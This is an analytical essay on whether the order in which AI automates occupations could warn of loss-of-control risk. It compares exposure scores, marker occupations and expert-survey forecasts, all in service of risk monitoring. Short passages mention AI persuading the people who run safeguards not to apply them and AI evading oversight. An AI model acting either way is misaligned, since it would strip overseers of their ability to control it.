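# The order in which occupations are automated as an early warning signal of AI risk

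## What the signal would have to show

AI systems take over some kinds of work before others. Machine translation, for instance, cut into the market for human translators several years before AI coding assistants came into wide use. This order might provide an early warning because some jobs require abilities that could be dangerous in other settings, such as working for days without supervision, persuading people, or doing original research. An AI system that can do one of these jobs probably has the ability it requires.

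Such a warning would fill a gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists real-time indicators of rapid capability gains as one thing forecasters lack. It recommends indicators such as the share of code that AI agents write inside AI companies, and the number and length of the experiments they run. Those figures are mostly in the companies' own records. Watching jobs is appealing largely because governments already publish employment statistics.

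The early warning signal discussed here would warn of AI that people might fail to control. CBS News' *Anthropic is tracking which jobs are most exposed to AI* uses "early warning system" in a different sense, for a system that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built to track AI's reach into American occupations. That system warns of harm to workers.

### Jobs, tasks and what AI does to them

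Economists who study automation treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks. A task is a unit of work that produces an output, such as moving an object, performing a calculation or reconciling an account. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains the focus on tasks in its review of automation forecasts by noting that technology has dramatically changed what secretaries and software engineers do, yet both occupations still exist.

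Researchers usually take their list of tasks from O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. Its current release lists 1,016 occupational titles and 18,838 task statements, along with ratings of the abilities and skills that occupations require. Researchers can use it to score work that AI has never been used for, or to match a record of AI use to an occupation.

Exposure, automation and displacement are distinct but easily confused, and translators illustrate the difference. An exposure score measures how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, regardless of what then happens to employment. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives the example of a teacher who could grade homework more efficiently with AI. Translation scores high on several such measures, according to Epoch AI's comparison.

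Automation is a stronger claim. It means that AI does a task to an acceptable standard and no person does it, so an AI that only helps a worker doesn't count. In a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that Epoch AI describes, an AI assistant raised customer support agents' productivity by 14%, but the agents still answered the customers. Translation came closer to automation. Yilmaz and colleagues compared the language pairs that received Google's AI translation in 2016 and 2017 with those that did not. The value of online translators' transactions fell by about 30% in the affected pairs, relative to the others. The fall was concentrated in routine work, and there was no decline in "transcreation", which adapts a text more freely for a new audience. Customers were presumably using the machine instead. Nobody knows how much proofreading they did themselves, so some of the labor may only have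 moved from the translator to the client.

Displacement is a fall in the number of people employed in an occupation because of automation, and the translation evidence doesn't measure this. A 30% drop in transaction value means that less money was spent on an online market, but translators might have stayed in the trade at lower prices or moved into transcreation. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reports falls of 20–50% in online demand for skills such as writing and translation, but those figures cover demand for freelance work, not the number of people employed. The review also explains that employment need not fall, because cheaper output can lead customers to buy much more of it and new tasks can appear for people to do. Translators are highly exposed to AI, and it has automated some of their tasks, but employment data would be needed to show how many of them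 it has displaced.

### Three abilities that matter for risk

Researchers in this area worry most about loss of control, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as AI coming to operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. The paper lists autonomous action and planning, persuasion, and AI research and development among the abilities that could undermine control.

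Long unsupervised work matters because a system that runs for longer has more opportunities to do something nobody wanted. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had not caught, and that the company paused access to it. Persuasion matters because an AI system could convince the people who operate safeguards not to apply them. Research matters because AI that does AI research could speed up the development of its own successors, leaving people less time to react.

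The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that experts disagree on what combination or level of abilities loss of control would require. Evidence that AI has one of the three abilities is therefore a reason for concern, but far from proof of danger.

### The claim and its two links

For the order in which occupations are automated to warn of danger, two things must be true. First, AI must automate jobs in an order that tracks the order in which it gains abilities. Second, the abilities that job automation reveals must be the dangerous ones, and it must reveal them early enough for someone to act.

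In *Evaluating the Risk of Job Displacement by Transformative AI*, Ajimoti, Tomaz and colleagues ask whether employment data can give early warning of AI safety risks, by which they mostly mean job loss and the political instability it might cause. They matched one week of conversations with a Claude model to Brazil's monthly records of jobs created and lost from 2021 to 2024. Employment trends did not differ detectably between the ten occupational groups where Claude most often assisted people and the ten that used it least (p = 0.53). Their model did not fit the ten groups where Claude most often did the task itself, which is where displacement should appear first. A before-and-after comparison around the launch of GPT-4 also found no effect, but it relied on an assumption of parallel trends that did not seem to hold. The study shows that researchers can assemble such a signal from public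 data, but it provides little evidence about whether the signal would work.

"Jobs fall" is also ambiguous, since an observer could be watching any of these:

- **the capability order**, the sequence in which AI becomes able to do tasks or jobs, as tests show it;
- **the use order**, the sequence in which people put AI to work in occupations, as usage records show it;
- **the employment order**, the sequence in which occupations lose jobs.

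For translators, the capability arrived when machine output became good enough, and use began when customers switched to it. The employment effect occurs if and when the number of translators falls. A predicted order, by contrast, ranks tasks or occupations in advance by how soon AI will automate them.

Danger depends on what AI can do, so a warning must ultimately rest on the capability order. Job automation is useful evidence of capability because tests are often poor stand-ins for real work. *Towards Better Milestones for Monitoring AI Capabilities*, an essay on how to choose signs of progress, points out that GPT-4 could pass the bar exam while lacking the memory and reliable extended reasoning that practicing law requires. Nobody loses money when a test score misleads, but a firm that hands real work to AI has money at stake and will usually find out if the AI can't do the job.

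### How jobs could fall out of step with abilities

Occupations may not be automated in a clear order. In a forum exchange, *What would a plausible capabilities timeline look like*, one participant argues that AI learns to do part of a job cheaply, companies reorganize around that part, and the progression of eliminated jobs becomes "weird and sometimes ill-defined", so a timeline of capabilities is better. Another replies that people have usefully discussed displacement for centuries, and that it is worth tracking even when it is partial. The first then suggests measuring each year how many hours of human labor it takes to make a particular thing, such as a pencil. That seems an improvement because the number keeps its meaning when job titles change, though the measure is much harder to apply to new software than to a pencil.

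Even a well-defined job can persist after AI becomes able to do it. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues criticize most exposure scores for measuring whether automation is feasible but leaving out the economic, legal and social factors that determine how fast it happens. Job cuts can also happen without any new AI ability, because AI has become cheaper or because an executive has overestimated what it can do.

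In its work on the jobs transition, OpenAI found that since early 2024 unemployment has risen more in some less-exposed occupations than in those it classed as facing the greatest AI risk. It cautions that this doesn't rule out an effect from AI, since the first signs may appear in hiring, entry-level openings or wages. Anyone who waits for unemployment to rise may therefore miss them.

### How the warning could miss the danger

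Even if jobs were automated in step with AI abilities, those abilities might not be the ones that matter for risk. People once took skill at chess as a sign of general reasoning, until search programs won without it. A long run of automated jobs can mislead in a similar way if they all depend on one ability that AI already has. *Towards Better Milestones for Monitoring AI Capabilities* describes an imaginary robot that masters skiing, tennis, gymnastics and swimming in quick succession and looks ready for every Olympic event, until someone notices that it has never played a team sport. And some dangerous abilities aren't part of any occupation, such as evading oversight, which is also on the Singapore Consensus's list.

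The signal would also have to come early enough. Karnofsky, in *"Technological unemployment" AI vs. "most important century" AI*, argues that AI able to automate science could arrive before AI that causes lasting mass unemployment. If AI replaced three million truck drivers, they would find other work. To keep them out of work for good, AI would have to beat them at essentially every job they could do, including jobs that need dexterity or human company. AI might be able to automate science without being able to do those jobs. This is a strong argument against using the national unemployment rate as a warning, but a weaker one against watching single occupations, which can shrink while total employment holds up.

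Secrecy is harder to overcome. Two participants interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) raised the possibility that AI companies would keep their models internal for a competitive edge in research. Such a model could be doing dangerous work before any occupation outside the company had changed. The signal would then become visible only after the danger it warns of, so its lead time would be negative.

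### Marker occupations

The automation of most occupations would be little evidence about the three abilities, so a usable signal would concentrate on a few "marker occupations", whose automation would be evidence that AI has a particular risk-relevant ability. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a similar idea, which it calls "canaries". Experts map which advances in AI depend on which others, then watch for the advances that would make many more possible. Marker occupations differ from canaries in that their automation would be evidence of an ability AI already has, rather than a step towards a danger.

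A good marker has to pass three tests: the job cannot be done without the ability, few other barriers protect it, and someone measures it often. The logic of the first two is easiest to see as a ratio:

P(job automated | AI has the ability) ÷ P(job automated | AI lacks the ability)

How much an observer learns when a job is automated depends on how much more likely that was if AI has the ability in question than if it doesn't. This ratio is lower if AI can do the job without the ability, or if licensing or custom protects the job. Suppose, with invented figures, that an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that AI has the ability, and that the job would be automated within a year with probability 0.6 if it does and 0.05 if it doesn't. The ratio is 12, and seeing the job automated should raise the 10% to about 57%. If a licensing rule cuts the 0.6 to 0.1, the ratio drops to 2, and the same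 event raises the 10% only to about 18%. A protected job would probably survive whether or not AI has the ability, so its survival is little evidence that AI lacks it.

Job titles are usually too coarse for the first test. *Towards Better Milestones for Monitoring AI Capabilities* proposes, as one milestone, a customer service role in which AI decides when to give refunds, with no more supervision than a human agent gets. Automating that role would be evidence that AI can resist customers who try to trick it. The same role with a person approving each refund would be much weaker evidence, but employment statistics would not distinguish between the two.

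How often the signal can be measured depends partly on how often new data are published. Brazil counts jobs monthly, but descriptions of what people do in those jobs are updated more slowly. According to O*NET's *What's New?* page, the August 2026 release brought new data from workers and experts for 208 of the 912 occupations that have such data. Jobs also change while they are being measured. Once AI can handle the easy part of a job, people stop doing that part, and the old title then covers only the work AI still can't do.

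No occupation is likely to pass all three tests perfectly, so an observer has to decide how much doubt to accept. Cremer and Whittlestone favor a low threshold because they think monitoring a few false alarms does less harm than missing a major change. They concede that a badly chosen warning sign can distract from something more important.

### Measuring how well two orders agree

To check a predicted order against an observed one, researchers can use a rank correlation, a number from −1 (exactly reversed) to +1 (identical) for how closely two rankings agree. Spearman's version, when there are no ties, is

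ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of occupations, d is the difference between an occupation's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. Here is an invented case, with 1 as the first occupation to be automated:

| Occupation | Predicted | Observed | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translators | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Customer service representatives | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Programmers | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
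| Accountants | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Electricians | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences sum to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. With only five occupations, this is weak evidence of a good forecast. Of the 120 possible orderings, 14 would score at least as well, so a random guess would do so about 12% of the time. When occupations tie, as they often do on exposure scores, each gets the average of the ranks they share, and the researcher computes an ordinary correlation on those ranks instead of using this formula.

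Spearman's formula gives every occupation the same weight. In the table, the whole disagreement comes from programmers being automated first instead of third. Someone using programmers as the marker for long unsupervised work would care far more about that error than about the overall score of 0.7. The formula also leaves out dates, so a forecast with the right order scores +1 whether the five occupations are automated within five months or over fifty years.

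## Predicting the order from scores of what AI can do in each job

Exposure scores are the most common source of predictions to compare with the observed order of automation. Researchers have published scores for hundreds of occupations, and anyone can sort them from highest to lowest and treat the list as a forecast of which jobs AI will take over first. How well that works depends on what the researchers asked. Different jobs rank highest depending on whether they asked which jobs consist of following rules, which jobs resemble the text of AI patents, or which tasks a chatbot could speed up.

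### Routine tasks and bottlenecks

The oldest of these scores comes from Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), who argued that computers replace people in routine tasks, which a worker can do by following explicit rules, and make people more productive at tasks that require problem-solving or complex communication. They measured how routine each occupation was using existing ratings from O*NET's predecessor, such as how much "direction, control and planning" a job involves. Epoch AI recounts that their model fitted the evidence on demand for labor, but that AI later began to do tasks economists had classed as non-routine.

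Frey and Osborne (2013) built the first score for automation by AI across the whole economy. Drawing on the opinions of AI researchers, they labeled 70 occupations as fully automatable or not. They then picked nine O*NET variables for things that machines were bad at: perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, caring for others, originality, arts, finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in awkward positions (Steele and Cruz, 2026, *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*). They trained a statistical model on the 70 labels to predict from these variables whether a job is automatable, and used it to give each of 702 occupations a probability of full automation. The probabilities ranged from 0.003 to 0.99.

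By this measure, about half of US employment was at high risk, meaning a probability of automation above 70%. Arntz and colleagues later used the same scores to estimate risk based on individual workers' tasks, and put only 9% of employment across OECD countries at high risk.

Frey and Osborne's order depends on which abilities they listed as obstacles to automation. They treated persuasion as something machines are bad at, so a job that needs a lot of it ranks later, other things being equal, although telemarketers still came near the start. If AI turns out to persuade well, the ranking will be wrong about one of the abilities that a warning signal is supposed to track.

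### AI applications, patents and rubrics

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) chose ten applications in which AI was progressing quickly, including reading comprehension, image recognition, translation and abstract strategy games. They asked 2,000 online workers, 200 for each application, whether that application could be used for each of 52 human abilities in O*NET, but had no one judge whether AI could do particular tasks. An occupation's score combines the exposure of the abilities it requires, weighted by each ability's importance and prevalence in the job.

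Webb (2020) extracted verb-object pairs from the titles of AI patents and looked for similar pairs in about 18,000 O*NET task descriptions. A patent for recognizing tumors, for example, would raise the score of any occupation whose tasks include identifying growths in scans. Patents show what inventors are working on, so the method could in principle detect abilities before they reach the market. But Steele and Cruz point out that developers are more likely to patent inventions that involve hardware, so the score gives less weight to what a general-purpose chatbot can do.

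Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) had online workers rate about 2,000 work activities on 23 criteria for whether an activity suits machine learning, such as whether it follows rules and whether data on it exist. The resulting occupation scores range only from 2.83 to 3.91 on a scale from 1 to 5, with a standard deviation of 0.11. Because the scores are so close together, small errors in the ratings could change the ranking of many occupations.

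### Tasks that AI could do in half the time

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023) provides the most widely used score today. Human raters and the AI model GPT-4 judged whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, would let a worker do each O*NET task in half the time or less without loss of quality. A task counts as directly exposed if the model alone would be enough. Other tasks are exposed only with added software, such as a connection to a company's records, and the rest are not exposed.

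The tasks that need added software are the awkward ones, because the software may not exist yet. Eloundou and colleagues therefore published three versions of the score:

score = (directly exposed tasks + δ × tasks that need added software) ÷ all tasks

The weight δ is 0 in the version called α, ½ in β, which they prefer, and 1 in γ. Here is an invented job, an insurance claims adjuster with ten tasks that all count equally:

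| Tasks | Exposure | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write decision letters; summarize statements; translate documents; draft reports | Direct | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Look up coverage in company records; compare a claim with past claims; calculate payments from an internal price list | With added software | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Inspect damaged buildings; meet claimants on site; testify in court | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
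| **Score (total ÷ 10)** | | **0.40** | **0.55** | **0.70** |

A second job with five directly exposed tasks and five unexposed ones would score 0.50 in every version. That would put it ahead of the adjuster under α and behind under β and γ. The two jobs swap places when δ passes one third, even though the ratings of what AI can do in each task stay the same.

The same weight, δ, makes a large difference in real data. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, had seven AI models re-rate how exposed all 18,796 occupation-task pairs in O*NET are to an up-to-date AI agent. Most of the difference from the 2023 ratings was in tasks that would need software nobody has built. Their index counts fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores do when δ is ½, but more when δ is 0.

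They argue that no data can settle the right weight. That seems correct when counting the workers exposed today, because the weight expresses how much credit unrealized potential deserves. Choosing a weight to predict the order is easier, because we can wait and see which one produced the ranking closest to what happened.

### Which jobs come first

Epoch AI's review gives examples of the occupations at each end of the older scores and of the Eloundou scores:

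| Score | Near the top | Near the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks (2011 update of Autor, Levy and Murnane) | Office clerks, customer service clerks | Managers of small enterprises, drivers, health professionals |
| Frey and Osborne | Telemarketers, title examiners, hand sewers | Recreational therapists, emergency management directors |
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | Genetic counselors, financial examiners, actuaries | Dancers, fitness trainers, masons |
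| Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock | Concierges, mechanical drafters, morticians | Massage therapists, animal scientists, archaeologists |
| Webb | Clinical laboratory technicians, chemical engineers, optometrists | Animal caretakers, food preparation workers, mail carriers |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Mathematicians, blockchain engineers, accountants | Agricultural equipment operators, athletes |

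Epoch AI compared the scores occupation by occupation. Among the AI-focused measures, an earlier version of the Felten score and the machine-learning rubric matched best, but each explained only 8% of the variance in the other, a correlation of about 0.28. The other AI-focused pairs were uncorrelated. By these figures, choosing a different score would have produced an almost entirely different prediction.

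That comparison left out the Eloundou scores, which were not yet public. *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* (Rai, 2026) compares them with the Felten and Webb scores across 773 occupations. The Felten and Eloundou scores correlate at 0.86, so they share about three quarters of their variance even though they were built differently. Webb's score has almost no correlation with either (0.03 and −0.03).

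*Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a comparison of seven measures of exposure to AI by the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center. All seven gave plumbers minimal exposure, but they disagreed more about jobs near the high end. This is a problem for an early warning, which depends mostly on the occupations that are supposed to be automated first.

### Whether the scores measure AI or desk work

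Rai attributes the close match between the Felten and Eloundou scores to the fact that both largely measure how much thinking a job involves as opposed to manual work, so the match may not mean that both are right. The Felten score has a correlation of 0.85 with an index of cognitive ability and −0.91 with an index of manual ability, and the Eloundou score has correlations of 0.70 and −0.83. The ten applications behind the Felten score are also nearly interchangeable, since a single factor accounts for about 88% of the variation among them. This criticism doesn't apply to Webb's score, but Rai notes that nobody has tested whether that score measures what it should.

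I don't think this proves the order wrong.

Language models work with words and symbols, so any accurate measure of exposure to them would correlate with cognitive work. But Rai's result suggests that a much simpler rule, desk jobs before manual jobs, would reproduce most of the order. That rule doesn't help predict whether programmers will be automated before salespeople or researchers, because they all work at desks.

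For *US Job Market Visualizer*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had a language model score 342 occupations from 0 to 10 for exposure to AI. The published prompt describes exposure as "inherently high (7+)" for any job that can be done entirely from home on a computer, and includes example scores, such as 0–1 for roofers and 10 for telemarketers. Karpathy presents the site as a development tool, not as serious economics. Ranking occupations by these scores would largely reproduce the assumptions in the prompt.

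### An index built on Moravec's paradox

Most scores depend on what AI could do when the raters assigned them, so they go out of date. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, tries to avoid this by starting from Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard are often easy for machines, and vice versa. For example, a computer can beat the world champion at Go, but folding laundry in an unfamiliar house is still difficult for a robot. One explanation is that evolution had far longer to refine human movement and perception than mathematical ability.

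Evolutionary history is hard to measure, so Schaal uses a proxy. People differ enormously in mathematical skill but much less in their ability to walk or grasp things, which suggests that a large spread in human performance marks a skill that evolved late. The index combines this spread with three other factors:

- how much digital training data exists for the task;
- how much the task depends on tacit knowledge, which people have but struggle to put into words;
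- how far the human brain's design gives it an advantage over neural networks.

Three AI models rated about 19,000 O*NET tasks from 0 to 2 on each of the four factors. Schaal averaged the ratings across factors and models with equal weights, and counted each occupation's core tasks twice.

Online merchants, logistics analysts and graphic designers scored near the top, while riggers, power-line installers and quarry rock splitters scored near the bottom. Among broad categories, management, STEM and the sciences were the most exposed. Results in robotics fit the low scores for physical work. Nordqvist cites a 2025 competition in which the leading team completed only 12.4% of full household tasks, even in simulated homes.

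Where a ranking places scientific occupations matters for a signal meant to track research, and two rankings can agree well overall but differ on those few occupations. Schaal's index has a correlation of 0.72 with the Eloundou scores, yet Epoch AI notes that in the Eloundou scores, reliance on science and critical thinking went with lower exposure.

It is not yet known whether the index will stay accurate longer than its rivals. Schaal validates it mainly by showing that it agrees with the Eloundou scores, but language models did much of the rating for both, so the two may share the same biases. Schaal also acknowledges that examples in the instructions, such as debugging software, may have raised the scores of similar work.

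Schaal reports that the index is negatively related to several older scores, including Felten's, and suggests that the pattern of automation has changed. For Felten's score, this is hard to reconcile with Rai's figures. If both studies' correlations with the Eloundou scores held for the same occupations, the correlation between Schaal's index and Felten's score would be at least about 0.25. The discrepancy probably arises because Schaal's regression holds the other scores fixed, so a negative coefficient doesn't mean that the index and Felten's score are negatively correlated.

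### Swapping the AI model that does the rating

Researchers now often have AI models rate the tasks, because a model can rate thousands of them cheaply. The choice of model can change the conclusion. In *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026), Michelle Yin of Northwestern University reports that she and her co-authors gave the same task descriptions to GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. The share of occupations with high direct exposure ranged from 14% to 51%, depending on the model. When the team linked the ratings to local employment data, higher exposure predicted job losses with one model's ratings and job gains with another's.

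The reversal in the employment effect suggests that the models ranked occupations differently by exposure. A uniform increase in every occupation's score could explain the jump from 14% to 51%, but it would not have changed the ranking or the direction of the employment effect.

Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, report that the models' ratings were similar to one another for purely physical and purely linguistic work, and differed most for supervisors and for occupations that mix thinking with physical tasks. Schaal's three raters agreed moderately well, with correlations from 0.60 to 0.81, though even the highest correlation leaves about a third of the variance unshared.

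Combining raters helps somewhat. Mouchel and colleagues found that their seven models together ranked tasks more in line with actual AI use than the 2023 scores did, although part of the gain came from a finer scale with fewer ties. Giving the models news articles, research abstracts and workplace details mostly changed the overall level of the exposure scores and did little to improve the ranking. Steele and Cruz average five scores built by different methods. Averaging reduces errors that differ between scores, but it can't remove a bias that most of them share, such as a tendency to measure desk work.

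### The Bureau of Labor Statistics categories

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, published in August 2026, sort occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure relative to one another. The low group includes firefighters, dental hygienists and housekeeping cleaners. The very high group includes web developers, customer service representatives and personal financial advisors, and has 206 occupations in total, according to the technology news site TechInformed.

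The bureau combined five outside sources. Three compare AI's capabilities with the tasks or abilities in each job, and two draw on records of what people do with Claude and Microsoft Copilot. One of these two, *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), built its measure from 200,000 Copilot conversations. Using several sources makes the categories less dependent on any one method, and they are easy to cite and check because the bureau publishes them officially.

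These categories give only a very coarse predicted order, though. All 206 occupations in the very high group tie for first place, so the categories can't show whether web developers should be automated before financial advisors. An observer could test whether the very high group as a whole changes before the low group, but that is close to testing whether desk jobs are automated before manual ones.

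The Bureau of Labor Statistics itself uses exposure scores more modestly, to choose which occupations its staff should research for the official employment projections. It explained in a presentation on its methods that it used the Felten scores for this, and later the Eloundou scores. According to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, staff generally adjust a projection only where there is convincing evidence for a change, so a high score may not change an occupation's projection.

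### Exposure was never a forecast of job loss

When critics point out that highly exposed occupations are still hiring, people who build exposure scores answer that they never set out to predict job losses. The bureau attaches this warning to its categories, and its own projections show why. TechInformed reports that the bureau expects employment of customer service representatives to fall by 5% through 2035 and employment of web developers to grow by nearly 4%, although both are in the very high group. Lund and colleagues describe the Eloundou scores as "signals, not forecasts". Eloundou and colleagues stated the limits of their method clearly, as Lund and colleagues note, but later users often left those limits out.

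The defense is sound, since exposure includes work that AI only speeds up. A mismatch between a score and the employment order is therefore weak evidence against the score. The capability order is a fairer test, because the raters were at least judging what AI can do.

An Eloundou score estimates how much of a job AI could speed up at one time. Reading the scores as an order requires assuming that AI will fully automate the jobs with the largest exposed share first. That assumption can fail because a score averages over tasks, while a job can't be fully automated until AI can do the hardest of its essential tasks. For example, nine of one job's ten tasks might be exposed, but the tenth is repairing pipes in confined spaces. Another job might have only six exposed tasks out of ten, but the other four just need better office software. The first job scores higher, yet AI could well do all of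 the second job sooner.

### What to check before using a score

The first things to check about a score are its date and the question it answers. Frey and Osborne's score is a judgment about full automation with the technology of 2013, and the original Eloundou scores describe help from a language model in early 2023. Neither describes the AI agents of 2026, and a ranking that was reasonable for a chatbot may be poor for a system that can operate software by itself. Scores can also leave out occupations. Lund and colleagues point out that O*NET has no separate category for data workers, who prepare training data for AI systems, so no score built on it can rank them.

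Next, an observer can check how much of the order stays the same under reasonable changes, such as a different δ, another rating model, or a score built by another method. If programmers rank above accountants in every version, the observer can use that as a prediction. If the two swap places, it's better to record a tie. Yin similarly recommends that researchers publish a range of estimates instead of a single number. For a marker occupation, the range of ranks is more informative than the average rank.

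The score should also predict the order better than the rule that desk jobs are automated before manual jobs. The simplest test is to compute the rank correlation among desk jobs alone. If a score predicts the order well across all occupations but poorly among desk jobs, it adds little information about the occupations that matter to the signal.

The predicted and observed orders can share data, which makes comparing them partly circular and is easy to miss. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* presents a measure of "observed exposure", which counts a task only if the Eloundou scores rate it as feasible and people use Claude for it at work. Comparing the Eloundou scores with that measure would partly compare them with themselves. The bureau's categories have usage records among their inputs, so testing them against usage would also be partly circular. Whoever builds the signal should save a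 copy of the predicted order before the data for the observed order arrive, and should leave usage records out of the prediction if they plan to predict usage.

The three risk-relevant abilities need to be checked separately, because a good overall score can hide a bad assumption about any of them. Frey and Osborne assumed from the start that persuasion was an obstacle to automation. Schaal's index and the Eloundou scores give conflicting results for science. The Eloundou raters judged each task separately, so their scores don't measure whether AI could work through a series of tasks for several days without help.

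## Predicting the order by asking experts, and how their forecasts have fared

Exposure scores give an order but no dates. Surveys of AI researchers give both, and the best-known series began in 2016, long enough ago to check many of the forecasts. The researchers surveyed that year predicted fairly well how many things AI would be able to do by 2023, but they were much worse at predicting which ones.

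### Who the experts were and what they predicted

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. The response rate was 21%. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran similar surveys with 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023.

All three surveys included the same 32 tasks, called milestones, such as folding laundry and proving theorems. Each respondent forecast four of them, chosen at random. The instructions, included in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it in less than a year, whether or not any lab would choose to. The answers therefore predict the order in which AI will become able to do the tasks.

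In 2016, the median respondent gave AI an even chance of writing simple Python programs within 10 years, writing a best-selling novel within 30, and routinely proving publishable theorems within 50. For whole occupations, the median forecasts were 10 years for truck drivers, 13.5 for retail salespeople, 30 for surgeons and 50 for AI researchers.

The 2023 survey added seven tasks, bringing the total to 39. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that respondents expected AI to be able to do 33 of them within ten years. An earlier version of the paper (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) lists the other six, including wiring a new house (17 years), researching and writing a high-quality machine learning paper (19), proving publishable theorems (22) and solving a famous open problem in mathematics (27). This time, respondents expected retail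 salespeople to be automated before truck drivers, but they still placed AI researchers last of the four occupations.

Respondents also named an existing occupation they thought would be among the last to be automatable. The most common category was computer and mathematical jobs, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. This is nearly the reverse of the Eloundou scores, which put mathematicians near the top. Both could be right, since a high exposure score doesn't mean that AI can do the whole job. Or AI researchers may know the difficulties of their own kind of work better than those of other people's.

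### All tasks by 2047, all occupations by 2116

The 2023 survey asked about the end of the sequence in two ways. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the forecast reached 50% in 2116.

These dates should be close together, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks. There was a similar gap in 2016, when the dates were 2061 for all tasks and 2138 for all occupations. Some respondents that year instead estimated the probability of each happening within 20 years. Their median was 10% for all tasks and 0.01% for all occupations.

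Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, but they point out two differences between the questions. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then think of a job that would be among the last. Thinking through particular jobs may have reminded them of difficulties they overlooked when asked about "every task". In the earlier version of the paper, they add that some people may have pictured physical work only when they thought about occupations, or may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although they were told not to.

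The format of the answer also affects forecasts. In 2023, respondents who had to give a year for each probability put a 50% chance of AI doing every task 17 years away, while those who had to give a probability for each year put it 34 years away.

Framing effects this large make the dates hard to trust. The order may be more reliable, since a question format that roughly doubles every date doesn't change the ranking. But it isn't safe to merge a list of tasks with a list of occupations. In 2016, the median respondents expected AI to do every task in 40 years and the job of AI researcher in 50. These forecasts can't both be right if AI research consists of tasks.

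### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

Levermore (2023) checked the 32 milestones in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. A milestone counted as "feasible" if a lab could build the system within a year, so Levermore compared what AI had publicly done by February 2023 with the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey. By this count, AI had met 10 milestones, and the experts had expected about 9.

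To grade the individual forecasts, Levermore used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and what happened:

Brier score = Σ(p − o)² ÷ n

Here p is the probability given to an event, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and n is the number of forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The experts gave a 90% chance that AI could win the World Series of Poker in time. AI could, so that forecast adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the sum. Levermore put their forecast for simple Python programs at 10%. AI could write them by 2023, so that forecast adds (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81.

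The experts' score was 0.21. Another copy of the post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, gives 0.19, but the forecasts and outcomes in Levermore's table produce a score of 0.21.

This score reflects two skills, predicting how many milestones AI would meet and predicting which ones. Levermore separated them by randomly shuffling the forecasts among the milestones, which keeps the same set of dates but removes their order. A worse score after shuffling is evidence that the original order contained information. The shuffled forecasts scored 0.31.

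That was only one random shuffle, though, and it scored unusually badly. The average score over all possible shuffles of Levermore's table is about 0.27, and about one shuffle in nine does at least as well as the experts. Someone who expected 9 of the 32 milestones to be met, but had no idea which, could give each a 28% chance and score about 0.22, better than the average shuffle. Levermore rounded the experts' probabilities down to 10%, 50% or 90%, which probably made their forecasts less accurate, so they may have known more than their score reflects. But the score alone is weak evidence that they had the order right.

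### Text and code came early, games and robots late

About 70% of the experts' total penalty comes from six milestones that Levermore scored as having a 10% chance and that AI then met. They were:

- writing simple Python programs;
- transcribing speech;
- answering open-ended factual questions;
- answering questions that have no settled answer;
- explaining moves in computer games;
- recreating a filmed scene from a new angle.

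Most of these involve language or code. Levermore concluded that AI had progressed faster than the experts expected in text and coding, but more slowly in games and robotics. The experts had expected AI to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds within 4 years and to fold laundry within 5.5. AI had done neither by 2023.

Moravec's paradox fits the delay in robotics but not the delay in games. The delay in games may be partly because Levermore could only count what labs had shown in public, and few labs have much reason to master Angry Birds. Still, better models didn't make games trivial. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gave AI only about an 80% chance of being able, by the end of that year, to play Pokémon or a similarly hard game without special training as well as a typical ten-year-old.

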